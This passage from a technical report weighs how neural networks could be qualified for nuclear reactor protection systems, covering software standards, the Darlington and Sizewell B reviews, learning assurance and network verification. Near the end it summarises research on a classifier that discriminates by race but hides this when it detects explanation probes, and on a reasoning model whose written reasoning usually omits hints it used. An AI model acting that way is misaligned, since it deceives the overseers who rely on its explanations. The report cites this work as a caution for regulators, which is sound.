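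Functional diversity may deserve to rank higher in the table. One network could estimate the fuel's margin to overheating while another looked for a coolant leak, and the two would have to learn different things. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces the chance that both fail together. The penalty experiment changed the training objective but not the task.

Equipment diversity, such as using two makes of processor, protects against a fault in either processor but does almost nothing about a network's own errors, because a frozen network computes practically the same answer on both. Human diversity helps only to the extent that the two teams make different choices, above all about where they get their training data.

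### The case for using several networks anyway

An ensemble, which is a group of networks used together, is easy to build and usually reduces errors from chance events in training. It can also outvote one bad member. When two networks give very different estimates, the control system can trip the reactor or call for an operator. Gottschalk and colleagues found the lowest correlations where the networks were least certain, so an ensemble should give its best warnings on ambiguous inputs.

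But the networks still learn from related data and find the same demands hard. The separate halves in the letter experiment came from one collection, so anything missing from the collection was missing from both. For a protection system, ρ matters most in accidents unlike those in the training data, and experiments that draw their training and test images from one source can't measure it there. Results from Nogueira and colleagues hint that ρ may be higher in unusual cases, since they imply correlations between faulty programs of roughly 0.7 on ordinary tests and nearly 0.8 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The forecasting benchmark is a reason to hope that the failures of very different architectures are less correlated, but it has not shown that they are independent.

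An ensemble is therefore a sensible way to improve one channel or one system, but a poor substitute for a diverse backup. Even with a ρ of 0.25, two networks that each miss one demand in 1,000 would both miss about one in 4,000. NRC reviewers give diversity either full credit or none, and on present evidence it is more reasonable to give separately trained networks none.

An applicant would need a great deal of data to prove that a particular pair has a low ρ. Suppose each network fails on one demand in 100, and the applicant wants to claim that both fail together on about one in 10,000. The correlation would have to be no more than about 0.01. By Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation, showing this would take between 27,000 and 140,000 test demands with known right answers, even if the true correlation were zero. Testing the pair directly as one system would take about as many. Smaller samples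 can mislead. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated published comparisons of image classifiers and found margins of error too wide to support many of the differences between models.

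## Qualifying software by how it was developed

Diversity limits the harm from one software fault, but each system still has to work well enough by itself. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, the random-failure models developed for hardware do not work for complex software. Regulators therefore rely heavily on how a program was specified, designed, checked and changed when they decide whether to qualify it (accept it as fit for its safety function).

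### Why regulators judge the process

The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) traces the difficulty to the discontinuous nature of software. If a pipe holds at 100 bar and at 200 bar, an engineer can be confident that it will hold at 150. A program that gives the right answer at 100 and 200 may take a different branch at 150 and give the wrong one. Successful tests are therefore weaker evidence about untested conditions, and the effect of a change is harder to predict. The committee's study group thought even programs of modest size must be assumed to contain design faults. It found that mistakes in the requirements are generally the most damaging.

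Developers respond with a chain of documents. Suppose the reactor must trip if coolant pressure stays below a limit for 0.2 seconds. A reviewer should be able to trace that requirement to a paragraph of the design, then to a routine in the code, and then to the tests that exercise the routine. This traceability has to work in both directions so that reviewers can find missing functions as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Someone other than the author checks each new document against the one before it.

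A good development process should leave fewer faults in software, but nobody can convert the quality of the process into a failure rate. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for the regulator, notes that few theories connect the use of a technique to the reliability of the finished system. The experts who write standards draw on the systems they have assessed, and they rarely record their reasons. Another study for ONR concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. Confidence in process evidence therefore rests on engineering experience, which does not yet exist for a new technology.

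### What the standards demand at the highest class

Two standards contain most of the detailed requirements. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first, IEC 880, in 1986 and later renumbered it IEC 60880. It covers software for Category A functions, such as tripping the reactor. The American standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, which the NRC endorses in a regulatory guide, adds criteria for computers to the general criteria in IEEE 603.

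Both standards divide the work into phases. The developer writes the software requirements, then the design, then the code, puts the code on the real hardware, and tests the complete system against the original requirements. A separate team verifies the result of each phase before the next one relies on it. Under IEC 60880, the verifiers have their own management and exchange comments with the developers in writing so that an auditor can follow what happened. IEEE 7-4.3.2 likewise assigns oversight of verification to an organisation separate from development. Both standards also cover the tools, because a faulty compiler can put a fault into a correct program. The developer must control the version of every document, source file and tool under both standards.

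The standards favour simple programs. A typical protection program runs in an endless loop that reads the sensors, calculates, compares the results with the setpoints and sets the outputs. It should do nearly the same work on every pass, even during an accident. IEC 60880 therefore discourages features that make running time or memory use depend on events, such as interrupts, which let an outside signal suspend a calculation.

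Designers need this regularity to guarantee a response time. If a loop takes 50 milliseconds and the pressure drops just after the program has read the sensors, the program takes up to one pass to detect the drop and another to change the output. The worst case is about 100 milliseconds, which analysts can add to the time the rods take to fall. They would not have this figure if the loop time varied with the program's inputs.

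### The two legs of the British justification

*Sizewell B*, in Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, reports that the nuclear inspectorate wanted three things before it would accept the plant's computers: excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product. These demands have since developed into the two-legged approach used in UK practice.

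The production excellence leg covers all of the supplier's work from the first specification to the commissioned system, including design practice that meets accepted standards, a modern quality management system and tests of every system function. According to MathWorks' *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace*, the operator EDF judges this leg against IEC 60880 and related standards.

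Independent confidence building is a separate assessment of the finished product by people who did not make it. EDF Energy's (2024) example framework for bought-in devices gives options that include static analysis (examining code without running it), black-box tests, commissioning tests and records of earlier use. Static analysis is mandatory at Class 1, according to MathWorks, which sells a tool for it. Under EDF's current rules, reproduced in Stroud's (2026) *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, an applicant cannot count the same piece of work towards both legs.

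A supplier can make up for weaknesses in production excellence, the first leg, with compensating measures aimed at each gap. If a manufacturer kept poor records of its engineers' competence, the operator can review their CVs. If the manufacturer skipped some module tests, it can run them late. When ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, it noted significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the computer platform proposed for Class 1 use. It still accepted the design at that stage because the applicant had a suitable programme to address the shortfalls.

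The guidance does not make clear how the two legs combine. ONR's 2021 study found three possible readings. Each leg might have to show by itself that the software is fit for purpose. The first leg might show this while the second looks for weaknesses. Or the first leg might cover only the quality of the process and its products, leaving the second to show fitness for purpose. In *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025), Adelard's chief scientist mentions ongoing industry research on the right balance between the two legs. The choice of reading seldom decides the outcome for ordinary software, because both legs are usually reasonably strong, but it could for a neural network.

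### Darlington: checking finished software against tables

The four reactors at Darlington, near Toronto, were the first in Canada to rely on software for the whole decision to shut down. Each reactor has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops rods into the core and one that injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The two systems use different computers and programming languages, and each shuts the reactor down when at least two of its three channels call for it. Each system had to be available at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about nine hours of outage a year.

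In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the utility Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to computers. By 1987 the software had passed extensive tests, but the board doubted its quality and hired the computer scientist David Parnas. He found the documentation too poor for anyone to judge whether the software was adequate and recommended a redesign. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston later interviewed most of the parties for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993).

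Ontario Hydro and the developer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, refused, saying that the code had a good history and copied the logic of a proven hardware system, so a rewrite might add faults. Their position weakened in November 1988, when the utility's own review found that the software fell short of its original design standards and compared poorly with the intent of IEC 880. In January 1989 Parnas proposed keeping the code and checking it mathematically.

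Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure:

1. The developers restated the required behaviour in precise mathematical tables.
2. Another group worked backwards from the code and wrote a table for each routine, giving its outputs purely in terms of its inputs.
3. A third group, independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables and analysed every difference.
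4. The utility and developer presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough run by an independent consultant.

A made-up example shows the kind of mistake this can catch. Suppose a routine must trip the reactor when a pressure reading r reaches a setpoint s, and hold the trip until r has fallen more than 0.1 below s, so that noise does not switch it on and off. The programmer's code calculates the margin s − r, sets the trip if the margin is less than zero, and clears it if the margin is more than 0.1.

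| Reading | Required output | Output of the code |
|---|---|---|
| r > s | Trip | Trip |
| r = s | Trip | Same as on the last pass |
| s − 0.1 ≤ r < s | Same as on the last pass | Same as on the last pass |
| r < s − 0.1 | No trip | No trip |

The rows cover every possible reading, so a reviewer can see that no case is missing. The second row shows the difference, and analysts then have to decide whether it matters. A random test would be unlikely to land exactly on the setpoint.

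The work was extensive for such small programs. The first shutdown system had only about 2,500 executable lines. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week on the project for a year, with almost no software tools. One sample routine of 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables.

Craigen and colleagues put the effort at 35 person-years and the cost at about C$4 million, a quarter of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly gives $18 million in one place and more than $30 million in another. His lower figure is a rough calculation that seems to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. Craigen and colleagues report a peak of 25 to 30 people, so their labour figure is probably closer. The delay cost more than any of these estimates, because it lasted at least two or three months and interest was C$20 million a month. The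 utility had expected computers to save it about C$1 million.

The participants disagree about what the review achieved for its cost. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that it exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, which earlier tests and reviews had missed. The utility and developer said that it found no safety-related problem, and Kelly saw no increase in safety. Craigen and colleagues concluded that an earlier version had safety-related discrepancies and that the developers changed the code in a few instances. Their findings make Kelly's view hard to accept, but nobody measured a failure rate before and after the review, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

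Kelly's more technical complaint is that the proofs did not cover the operating kernel, the compiler or timing. A table derived from source code describes what the programmer wrote, which may differ from what the processor runs.

The board allowed full-power operation in February 1990 but called the software unsuitable in the long term and ordered a redesign. Until the redesign was complete, according to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because checking even one change might have required repeating the whole verification.

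For the new version, the engineers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. They checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design in separate, smaller steps. They listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to one module. They also proved results for a range of values of each constant, so someone could later adjust a setpoint within its range without a new proof. The regulator then audited part of the software, choosing which part only after the developers had finished so that they could not prepare it specially.

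Wassyng worked on the original check, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Still, the costs alone make plausible the lesson that checking is cheaper when developers design for it. Asmis, who had written about the Darlington review with Parnas, describes a model of software approval that grew out of that review. In this model, regulators emphasize testing, systematic inspection, standard processes and qualified people.

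### Sizewell B: analysis, testing and a backup without software

Britain faced a similar decision at Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Westinghouse supplied a computer-based primary protection system designed to protect against all the faults in the plant's design basis. A minister told Parliament that there would also be a secondary system without computers (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system used established British technology (Hansard, 1991), and the inspectorate would not let the operator load fuel until it had assessed the protection systems. Each system had four channels and used two-out-of-four voting.

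The operator, Nuclear Electric, reviewed and analysed the software itself as part of its safety case. As at Darlington, much of this work came after the supplier had written the code, so *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) calls the static analysis retrospective. The analysts used MALPAS, a British set of tools that translates a program into a simpler notation, then traces the paths through the code and finds errors such as variables that are read before they are set. MALPAS also works out the mathematical relation between a routine's inputs and outputs and compares it with a specification, automating part of what the Darlington teams did by hand.

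Nuclear Electric also compared the machine code in the plant's memory chips with the source code to show that both compute the same results, so that the proofs about the source apply to what the processor runs. This comparison closes the gap Kelly complained of at Darlington as far as the compiler is concerned, but it does not settle questions of timing.

In dynamic testing, engineers run the finished program with simulated plant signals and check its response. This tests the hardware, timing and code together, so it can reveal faults that analysing the code alone would miss. Nuclear Electric's researchers also worked out how to randomise a plant model so that the tests followed the operational profile, which is necessary for estimating a probability of failure from the results.

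*The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) found that both systems met their reliability requirements. The figure assigned to common-cause failure, not random hardware failure, limited the reliability that could be claimed for each system, so better hardware would have made almost no difference, as in the beta-factor example. However much static analysis the operator did, a person still had to decide how low the common-cause figure could be.

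The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations later advised that safety cases should rely on software only for the modest level of reliability that can be demonstrated. It also rejected claims of extremely high reliability that assume two software systems are completely independent. Sizewell B avoided the second problem because its secondary system contained no software.

British operators still use the method. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineering company Atkins would use MALPAS to check the protection software for Hinkley Point C. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof done with the tool. The check must be complete before any fuel is loaded.

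### Where a neural network breaks the chain

With one hidden layer of 100 units, the twenty-sensor network that estimates the fuel's margin to overheating would have 2,201 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of executable lines in Darlington's first shutdown system. A programmer wrote each of those lines for a purpose, even if the documents explained it badly, whereas no one could write down a purpose for any of the network's parameters.

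The first problem is with the requirements. Engineers can write a requirement that the estimate be within two percentage points of the true margin in every analysed accident, but the training algorithm works only from examples. The training data are therefore in effect the specification, as Adelard argues in its 2026 study for ONR, and they are likely to disagree with the written requirement somewhere.

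The next step, from specification to implementation, leaves no documents when a component is machine-learned. A conventional developer produces a design that a reviewer can read before anyone writes code, whereas training uses only a numerical search to get from the data to the finished parameters. According to Adelard, this removes much of the benefit of following a development standard, because each phase is supposed to catch the faults of the one before. Verifiers working to IEC 60880 or IEEE 7-4.3.2 could check the data and the training program, but they could not determine from either what the network had learned.

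In principle, analysts could still write Darlington's tables for a network. Suppose the units replace negative sums with zero. For any given pattern of units at zero and units above it, the network's output is just a weighted sum of the sensor readings, which makes one row of a table. With d inputs and one layer of n units, the number of rows is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. For three inputs and ten units the limit is 176 rows, which a patient team could check. For twenty inputs and 100 units it is about 7 × 10²⁰. A trained network would normally have fewer rows than the limit, but almost certainly far too many to read. The rows would also be hard to review, because no engineer had a reason for drawing the boundary between one row and the next where training happened to put it.

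The third difficulty is correcting errors. Darlington's redesign let engineers change a constant within its proven range without changing anything else. To correct a network's error, the developer has to change the data or the training method and retrain, which can alter the answer for every input. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the result for any but the simplest models, and expects such corrections to introduce new errors. Even presenting the same examples in a different order can produce a noticeably different network. The developer therefore has to repeat all the tests after each correction, including those the network passed before.

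These problems also weaken the independent leg. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundaries, such as readings just above and below a setpoint, because the code's behaviour between boundaries is predictable. Adelard warns that networks can go wrong far from any expected boundary, and doubts that in many cases any amount of testing could give as much confidence in them as assessors expect for conventional software.

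ONR's 2021 study raises the question of how anyone could carry out the "complete, and preferably diverse, checking" that the British principles call for when a system has so many possible inputs. If each leg must establish fitness for purpose by itself, a sizeable neural network would probably fail on both. If only the independent leg must establish it, an applicant would depend almost entirely on tests of a component that nobody can inspect. Compensating measures help little because each fills a specific gap, such as a missing module test, and a network has no modules with separate requirements to test.

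Adelard had a wide range of systems in mind, including image recognition and language models, so its conclusions may be too pessimistic for a network with three inputs and ten units, where a developer could list everything the network does. But developers usually want networks for harder problems, and for those they would need some other kind of evidence in place of a traceable design.

The 2021 study acknowledges that nobody has properly validated the standards that networks fail to meet, so one could argue that process evidence was never proof. But this lack of validation does not justify relaxing the standards for networks. Conventional software has decades of use behind it, and when it fails, engineers can usually find the fault and remove it. Relaxing the standards for networks would require evidence that they are reliable without those advantages.

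### The parts that can still qualify

A deployed network consists of a list of numbers, θ, and a program, called the inference code, that does arithmetic with them. The program's specification, to compute f(x; θ) for the approved θ, is complete and exact. Developers can write the code to IEC 60880, trace every line to that specification and have another team verify it. The example network needs 2,100 multiplications for each estimate. A processor that does only a million multiplications a second would finish them in about 2 milliseconds on every pass, well within a 50-millisecond loop.

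The Sizewell B methods work here too. Adelard's example is static analysis to prove that the inference code has no run-time errors, such as a number too large for its storage. Engineers can also compare the machine code with the source, and the stored parameters with the approved list. Even perfect results would show only that the plant is running exactly the network the developer trained, not that the network's answers are right.

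The hardware can undergo the same heat, vibration, earthquake and electrical interference tests as any other safety computer. This is easiest if the network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. ONR's 2021 study notes that assessors have traditionally examined source code and relied on processors with a long record of use, and that this becomes harder as designers move safety functions into specialised chips. A large network that needed such a chip would add to the problem.

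Configuration control, the discipline of recording and approving every version, carries over best to machine learning. Adelard thinks it need not differ much from normal practice, provided that it covers the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. Because development involves repeated experiments, the developer has to be especially careful to keep enough information to reproduce the network that goes into service, including the order of the training examples and the random starting values. A network built on another company's pre-trained model may not meet this requirement, because the buyer often cannot find out what data that model was trained on. With complete records, an investigator could retrain the network and reproduce a wrong answer, but might still be unable to tell which examples had caused it.

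## Evidence proposed in place of traceable design

An applicant who can't trace a network's parameters back to requirements has to justify the network on other grounds. Aviation regulators have concentrated on controlling the training data. Computer scientists have worked on proving properties of the trained network and on methods that explain its outputs.

### Defining a domain and covering it with data

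Aviation ran into the same problem because its software standards also depend on tracing requirements to code. In 2021, the engineering standards body SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis of how and why the existing standards can't be relied on for AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative to traceable design called learning assurance. The developer declares an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work, and provides evidence that it performs safely and reliably in them. As in conventional software, the evidence includes requirements, robustness tests and configuration control. It also includes controls on data collection, selection and labeling, and checks that the data are representative.

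For the network that estimates a reactor's margin to overheating, the developer might start by defining a domain of coolant pressures from 120 to 160 bar, a range of inlet temperatures and a range of power levels. The developer divides each range into ten bands, which gives 1,000 cells, and counts the examples in each. Simulator runs can fill the empty cells, and the developer sets aside separate examples from every cell for testing.

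This is practical for three quantities but not for all twenty sensors, which would have 10²⁰ cells. The developer could instead require examples for every pair of bands on every pair of sensors. The 190 pairs of sensors would have 19,000 cells in total, which is manageable. But an accident may be unusual because of how four or five readings combine, and data that cover every pair can still miss it.

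For a protection system, the data have to represent conditions that demand a trip rather than normal operation. Most of these data must come from a simulator, and engineers have the fewest real measurements of those conditions to check the simulator against.

Good data control can show that the developer gave the network suitable examples, but not what the network learned from them. It also doesn't help with a condition missing from the domain itself, such as a slow drift in one make of sensor.

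Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA offers only limited guidance on the earlier steps of defining the whole system's domain, deriving the learned component's domain from it, and tracing both to the network. Learning assurance replaces the trace from requirement to code with a trace from domain to data, which developers are still working out how to build.

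### Where the standards stand

Aviation has no finished rules for learned components yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet responded to them. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a second one will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. A reactor trip happens without human action, so the nearest aviation equivalent is what EASA calls advanced automation. The agency added that category to its guidance in June 2026, but not to its proposed rules.

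The matching industry standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, covers developing and certifying aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in mid-2027.

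Other sectors have published guidance on assuring machine-learned components, though none of it was written for reactors. The University of York published one example, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage includes a template for the part of the safety case it supports, which would suit British practice. But the templates only show where evidence should go, so an applicant could complete every template and still have weak evidence about accidents.

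ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's functional safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the learned component, a managed life cycle for each dataset, and a final assurance argument. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional standard that ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw.

ISO/IEC 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report, so it contains advice rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods that the developer can identify, and no known methods are enough for Class III. A network with three inputs and ten units might fit Class I or II, since an analyst can list everything it does, but a large image classifier would be much harder to place. In 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting a successor,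 the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. Adelard still listed ISO/IEC 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 among the current international standards in March 2026.

According to all of these documents, the developer should state safety requirements for the learned component, justify the data and verify the result separately. Like the nuclear software standards, they provide no way to derive a failure probability from this work.

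### Proving a property of a network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a neural network for every input in some range, instead of testing a sample of them. The most successful verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on each unit's value and carries them forward to the output.

Take a tiny network with one input x, a coolant reading scaled so that a certain accident produces values between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, and its output y is the estimated margin to overheating, in per cent:

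h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x + 0.5)

y = 8 + 4h₁ − 3h₂

The channel trips the reactor if y is below 10. The applicant wants to prove that it will do so for every x from −1 to 1.

The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1.5. Combining the maximum h₁ with the minimum h₂ gives the highest conceivable output, y = 8 + 4 − 0 = 12. This exceeds 10, so the proof fails. But no value of x produces that combination, because the two units rise together.

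A better method keeps track of x by putting straight lines above or below each unit. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below the line x + 0.5. Substituting these into the formula gives

y ≤ 8 + 2(x + 1) − 3(x + 0.5) = 8.5 − x.

The right-hand side is at most 9.5, when x is −1. That is below 10, so the channel always trips in this accident.

If the lines had not been close enough, the verifier could have split the range at x = 0. Below zero, h₁ is always 0, so y is at most 8. Above zero, both units are active and y = 6.5 + x, which is at most 7.5. So the true maximum is 8. Enough splitting always gives an exact answer, but each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases. With 100 such units, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers are practical only because good bounds settle most cases early and many units stay on or off throughout a narrow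 range.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a very large lookup table, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and produces a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

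Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). One is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their attempts to prove the properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The same properties are now a benchmark in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Three of the thirteen tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property holds in 139 checks and found an input that breaks it in the other 47.

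A quarter of the checks failed. Some of the properties concern only the scores, so a failure doesn't always mean dangerous advice, but random testing could easily have missed the inputs that caused these failures. Speed also matters, because a developer has to repeat every check after retraining. At 116 seconds each, all 186 checks take at most six hours of computing.

However, the proofs cover only the ten properties. People chose those properties and the encounters they apply to. A network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them describes.

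### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 checks from 24 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and refuting the rest. The field is growing, as the competition had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

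The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Sensible scores in chosen encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Limited effect of sensor errors; output in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Small control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | System stays safe from every state in a set | 12 of 12 |
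| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | Small changes to pixels don't alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier (vision transformer) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same, for changes of up to 1/255 of full brightness | 123 of 200 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest classifier has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the tool settled every check on it. The range of inputs and the kind of arithmetic matter at least as much, and the transformer benchmark also left out the easy cases. The example network for the fuel margin, with 2,201 parameters and twenty sensors, is small by comparison. A verifier could probably prove useful properties of it, though allowing wide ranges on all twenty sensors at once would make this much harder.

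The networks in the second row are the closest to nuclear equipment. Collins Aerospace supplied all three, which estimate the remaining life of a component from a series of sensor readings. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 inputs are wrong by 5% to 40%. The winner proved 45 of the 62 properties and showed that the networks violate the other 17.

Networks can be trained to make proofs easier, but this lowers their accuracy. For one set of small colour pictures, a network trained this way labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% were labelled correctly and would remain so under tiny changes in brightness. For changes four times as large, the two figures for a network trained to resist them were 57% and 35%.

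### Stability near an example and safety of the plant

Most of the properties in these benchmarks are local. For the reactor, checking a local property starts with one accident record in which the network correctly calls for a trip. The verifier then proves that the network still calls for a trip if every sensor reading moves by up to 1% of its range. The proof is useful because it rules out a missed trip caused by sensor noise within that limit around that record.

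But the proof covers only a tiny region. A box that extends 1% of the range either way on each of twenty sensors contains 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴, of all combinations of readings. A million such boxes would cover about 10⁻²⁸. Most of the rest is physically impossible, but nobody can say how much of the possible part lies outside the boxes. A network may also be stable but wrong, like the earlier one that estimated a margin of 20% when the true margin was 5%.

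Some properties apply to far more inputs. An applicant could try to prove that the network outputs a trip signal whenever the pressure is below a certain limit, whatever the other nineteen sensors read, or that the estimated margin never rises when only the coolant temperature rises. These proofs would rule out whole classes of strange behaviour in every copy of the network, which would also reduce the chance of a common-cause failure. The pressure rule could also run as an ordinary program beside the network, which would be simpler to justify.

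The regulator is mainly concerned with plant-level requirements, such as tripping the reactor whenever the fuel is close to overheating. No verifier can prove from the network alone that such a requirement is met, because the fuel's condition is not one of the network's inputs. The proof also needs a mathematical model of the plant that relates the fuel's condition to the sensor readings.

Researchers have done this for small systems. In the benchmark of small control systems, each network includes a controller, the equations of the thing it controls and the safety limits. The property to be proved is that a system starting in a safe set of states obeys the limits and stays in that set. The winner proved six of these properties and refuted six. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone and uses a network trained to imitate the drone as its equations of motion. The 68 properties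 that the winner proved therefore hold for the imitation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves the same way.

These systems have at most six state variables. A reactor accident model tracks pressure, temperature and flow in many parts of the plant, so a full proof of this kind is far from feasible today. For the foreseeable future, an applicant could combine local proofs and a few broad ones with an ordinary accident analysis, but would have to rely on engineering judgement to connect the proofs to the analysis.

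### How far to trust the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and have faults themselves. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The largest count, 955, was mostly due to a late bug in how the tool recorded counterexamples, so not all of these errors were false proofs.

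False proofs are also hard to catch. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proving all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. The tenth-place tool's results may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that answered "proved" every time would have received the same score.

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a plant computer rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues warn that an input very near the edge of a property can change from safe to unsafe depending on details of the software that runs the network. An applicant could allow for this by proving the property with a margin. If the requirement is a trip below 10%, a proof that the estimate stays below 9.9% would cover any realistic rounding error.

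Running several verifiers also helps, though their failures may not be independent. For example, the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which a small team built in two months with an AI coding assistant, uses some of the winner's methods. A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check line by line, which the organisers treat as a longer-term goal. Until then, a nuclear assessor would have good reason to treat a verifier like any other tool that could hide a fault in safety software.

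### Explaining a network's answers

A regulator has reasons to want explanations. They let an engineer judge whether a network's reason for calling for a trip makes physical sense, and they let an investigator look for the cause of a wrong answer. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as considering "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for such applications.

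The usual methods of explaining a network's answer estimate how much each input contributed to it. For a network like the two-unit example this can be exact, since the answer at any point is a simple formula. At x = 0.5 the estimated margin rises by 1 point per unit of x, at x = −0.25 it falls by 3 points per unit, and at x = −0.8 the reading has no effect. Each explanation is correct, but an engineer who generalised from one would be wrong about the other two. A reviewer of safety software needs the equivalent of every row in a Darlington table, and an explanation of one answer provides only one row.

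For larger networks the explanations are approximate and may not be faithful to what the network computed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the trained parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed everything the networks had learned. Some popular methods still marked almost the same pixels as important. Those methods were mostly picking out edges in the image. Others, including the simplest, passed the test.

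Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), attacked two methods that explain a model's output by altering the inputs and watching the output change. They built a classifier that judged real criminal-justice records by race alone, but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that the methods generate. The explanations then mostly pointed to the harmless rule. The weakness matters for reactors even if no vendor tries to deceive the regulator. Changing one sensor reading while holding nineteen others fixed often creates a combination that could not occur in a reactor, and a network's response to it is little evidence of how the network would behave in a real accident.

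Explanations in words have the same problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason for caution about tools like Argonne's, which uses generative AI to state a diagnosis in clear language, because a fluent account can persuade an operator whether or not it is true.

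Explanation methods are most useful for finding faults during development. If an explanation shows that a network relies on a sensor that should be irrelevant, the developer has something specific to investigate. A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence that the network is sound, and it should carry little weight in a safety case.

### Machine-written proofs of ordinary software

AI has meanwhile made it much less work to prove things about conventional programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company, working with the verification company Theorem, used its model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of proof used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs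 to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), which is more than any person could read. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker tests every step mechanically, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

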